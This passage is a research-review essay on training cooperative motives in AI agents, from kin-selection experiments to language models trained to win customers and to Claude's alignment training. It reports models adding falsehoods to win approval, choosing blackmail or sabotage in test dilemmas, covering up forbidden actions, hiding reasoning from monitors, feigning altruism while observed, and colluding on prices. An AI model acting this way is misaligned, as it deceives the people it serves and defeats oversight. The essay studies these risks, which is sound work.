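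In the first experiment, 64 Q-learners each had a different combination of six genes. They could recognise individual opponents but could not see their opponents' genes, and they learned to cooperate with those that were genetically similar enough. In the second, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each used one policy for all of them. They lived in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and cooperated more when most of their connections were within their own community.

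A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has nine neighbours. If five come from its own community, its average similarity to its neighbours is about 0.75, and cooperation is worthwhile when b is more than 1.34 times c. If only one comes from its community, the average similarity is about 0.49, and b has to be more than twice c.

The agreement with Hamilton's rule is unsurprising, because the rule follows from the reward that the researchers gave the agents. The experiments show that learners act on this motive, but they don't show that the motive would survive, because no agent reproduced and no gene changed. It might not survive in this form. Two random agents in the first experiment share half their genes on average, so an agent would help an average stranger whenever b is more than twice c. Such help would spread competing genes as much as the agent's own, which is why biologists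 measure relatedness against the population average.

Rosseau and colleagues plan to add reproduction and limited resources. They expect scarcity to leave fewer agents worth helping, because food given to a distant relative is no longer available to a close one. If type A shares 60 per cent of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20 per cent with each other, B and C might fight while A stays on good terms with both. These additions would directly test whether environmental structure changes which relatives agents help when their motive stays the same.

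### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies have a reason to train language models to sell more or attract more attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects the models' honesty. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

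For each item, the model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated readers with different personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the messages and picked one. The researchers then trained the model on the message most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to be truthful and did not reward them for lying.

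Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new items for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results of the second version.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its original version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
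| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which was the largest change. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. A trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Both models became more populist in the election task and more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour on social media.

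The readers saw only the messages, so they could not check a claim against the product description or the article. A model could therefore win votes with an attractive falsehood at no risk. This structural cause changed what the models were disposed to write.

The evidence is more mixed than the paper's name for the effect suggests. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, and it produced about three more misleading sales pitches in 1,024. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 40 per cent, but its sales hardly increased, so the added dishonesty wasn't a trade-off for success. Further training may have made the models less honest regardless of what readers preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from competition.

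The commercial incentive seems real. In El and Zou's study, people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Carrying a motive into new situations

Restraint that survives competition in training may still fail in situations that training did not cover. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps in each of four games and tested them on 100 new maps. Agents trained on more maps did better on the new ones, but sometimes did worse on familiar maps. Training with more varied partners also helped in some games.

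However, the study measured performance, not restraint. In one of the games, a version of Harvest, an agent can earn a high reward on a new map by taking the apples its neighbours leave.

Evidence from language models is more direct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of further training. They then measured how often it used blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to pursue its goal in fictional dilemmas.

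| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss the ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less, since the model was helping a person decide what to do rather than deciding how to act itself, yet it worked with far less text. Its quality was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate of harmful choices went back up to 19 per cent.

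The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. A developer who trains directly on a test can therefore stop it from detecting misbehaviour that remains in other situations.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can also change what a model learns from later training. Two models that received identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. The same examples of restraint can therefore teach different motives, depending on the model's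 earlier training.

Anthropic's researchers do not all sound equally confident. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

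This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw both outcomes, depending on the training data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) adds encouraging evidence. In that study, AI agents designed training against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of training, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those failures already had good tests, which is not true of every way an agent might exploit a rival.

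None of these experiments placed the retrained models in a commons or an arms race. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer might still strike first against a rival when a deadline approaches, as models did in the simulated crises described earlier.

There is also little evidence that models keep good values when they have strong incentives to abandon them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The natural next experiment is to give a model this ethical training and then, as El and Zou did, train it to win customers.

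### Proving a motive to others

A peaceful agent reassures its rivals only if they can tell that it is peaceful. Kydd's states showed this through their behaviour, but behaviour can be ambiguous. An agent that always leaves the last apple for its neighbour may care about the neighbour or may not like apples.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when an observer can tell the difference. They assume that an agent values

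own reward + λ × average reward of the others,

where λ is its altruism, which is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. Watching a single group generally leaves several explanations open. If the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, only one value of λ fits. In the example, the observer could pair the agent with a neighbour that has no use for apples. An altruist that likes apples would now take the last one, and an agent that dislikes them would still leave it.

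In simulated three-player games, the best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when given data from several groups and 0.352 when given data from one, where random guessing has an error of 1. In a cooking game, a competing method estimated the cooks' preferences so poorly that making its AI helper more altruistic did not benefit the cook it worked with, and sometimes made the cook worse off.

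The proof assumes that agents act almost optimally, know each other's rewards, are equally altruistic towards everyone and are not feigning altruism. An agent that knew it was being observed could behave generously in every group until it had a chance to gain a great deal by defecting.

Reading a language model's written reasoning might expose such a plan, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity, but a rival would need access to the network, which few companies would want to give. A company that did could still retrain the model after the inspection.

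### Agents that work for rivals

Many future agents will act for people or companies whose interests conflict, so even two perfectly loyal agents can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Allan Dafoe and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that making each AI system faithful to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, does not solve the problem of cooperation between principals.

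Giving agents regard for each other is an obvious remedy, but it can conflict with their duty to the people they represent. Suppose an agent is buying a machine worth 100 to its client from a seller who would accept anything above 60. The table shows the highest price that different agents would pay.

| Buyer's agent | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| Cares only about its client | 100 |
| Gives its client's gain a weight of 0.9 and the seller's 0.1 | 105 |
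| Gives its client's gain a weight of 0.7 and the seller's 0.3 | 130 |
| Gives both equal weight | No limit |
| Dislikes its client being behind (α = 0.5) | 90 |

The third agent would accept a price of 130 because the seller's gain of 70, at a weight of 0.3, makes up for its client's loss of 30. A seller's agent that recognised this motive could exploit it, and the client would soon choose another agent. The envious agent is harder to exploit, but it would reject a price of 95, at which its client would gain 5.

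Designers could instead train agents to avoid certain means, such as lies and threats, without giving weight to the other side's profit. Such an agent would still walk away at 100, but it would not invent a competing offer to lower the price. The dilemmas in *Teaching Claude Why* mostly concern this kind of restraint. The client gives up less profit than with open-ended generosity, but still gives up some wherever a lie would have worked, so competition may weaken this restraint too.

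Agents that care about each other can also harm outsiders. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two pricing agents that care about each other's profits might collude, avoiding a price war by overcharging customers. A designer who wants cooperation therefore has to specify who should benefit from it.

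### Motives, rules or both

The main argument for training social motives is that they can work where nobody is watching. An agent with regard for its neighbours has a reason to leave the last apple even if no one would record who took it, or if no contract covered the case. Social motives can also make cooperation easier to learn, as inequity aversion did. The arguments against relying on them, given above, are that competition may remove them, they may not carry over to new situations, and others may exploit them or doubt that they are real.

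Enforceable rules avoid several of these problems. Even selfish agents cooperate under a working contract, so nobody has to verify their motives, and an agent cannot gain by becoming more selfish. But the rules depend on an impartial enforcer and accurate records, and agents trained to win may find ways to cheat that the records miss, much as the trained sales models added small falsehoods that readers could not detect.

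Dafoe and colleagues listed understanding, communication, commitment and institutions among the abilities that cooperation needs. They also warned that these abilities can do harm. For example, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat.

The value of this work depends on what would happen without it. Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni address this in their 2022 essay series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above human level.) Fighting wastes resources, so very capable agents should usually prefer some bargain to a fight. They can reach a bargain if they can make binding commitments and prove what they privately know. Work on AI conflict therefore matters most where agents would lack these abilities or want conflict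 for its own sake, and where their developers would not correct the problem in time.

This argument supports building ways to commit and to verify claims early. It is also a reason not to train agents to dislike being behind others, since they would turn down some of those bargains.

Motives and rules can also produce restraint together. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player recorded as defecting gives the other x points, and each player weights its own reward by s and the other's by 1 − s. With perfect records, cooperation is the better choice when x is above (4s − 3)/(2s − 1). The table also shows the transfer needed with the poor records considered earlier, which miss some defections and wrongly list some cooperators as defectors.

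| Weight on own reward (s) | Payment needed, perfect records | Payment needed, poor records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Below 0.75 | None | None |

A little regard for others therefore makes up for weak enforcement. Weak enforcement can also help considerate agents survive. With perfect records and a payment of 0.75, selfish players still defect, but they gain only 0.25 from defecting instead of 1. Considerate players then spread if their probability of meeting their own kind is above one-ninth, compared with one-third without the payment.

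When the payment is above 1, everybody cooperates and earns 3. Selfish and considerate players then do equally well, so competition no longer removes the considerate ones, but it does not preserve them either. Their regard for others could disappear through random changes or later retraining without anyone noticing, because behaviour would stay the same as long as the rule held. Designers who want the motive as a safeguard in case the rule fails would have to keep testing their agents in situations where the rule does not apply.
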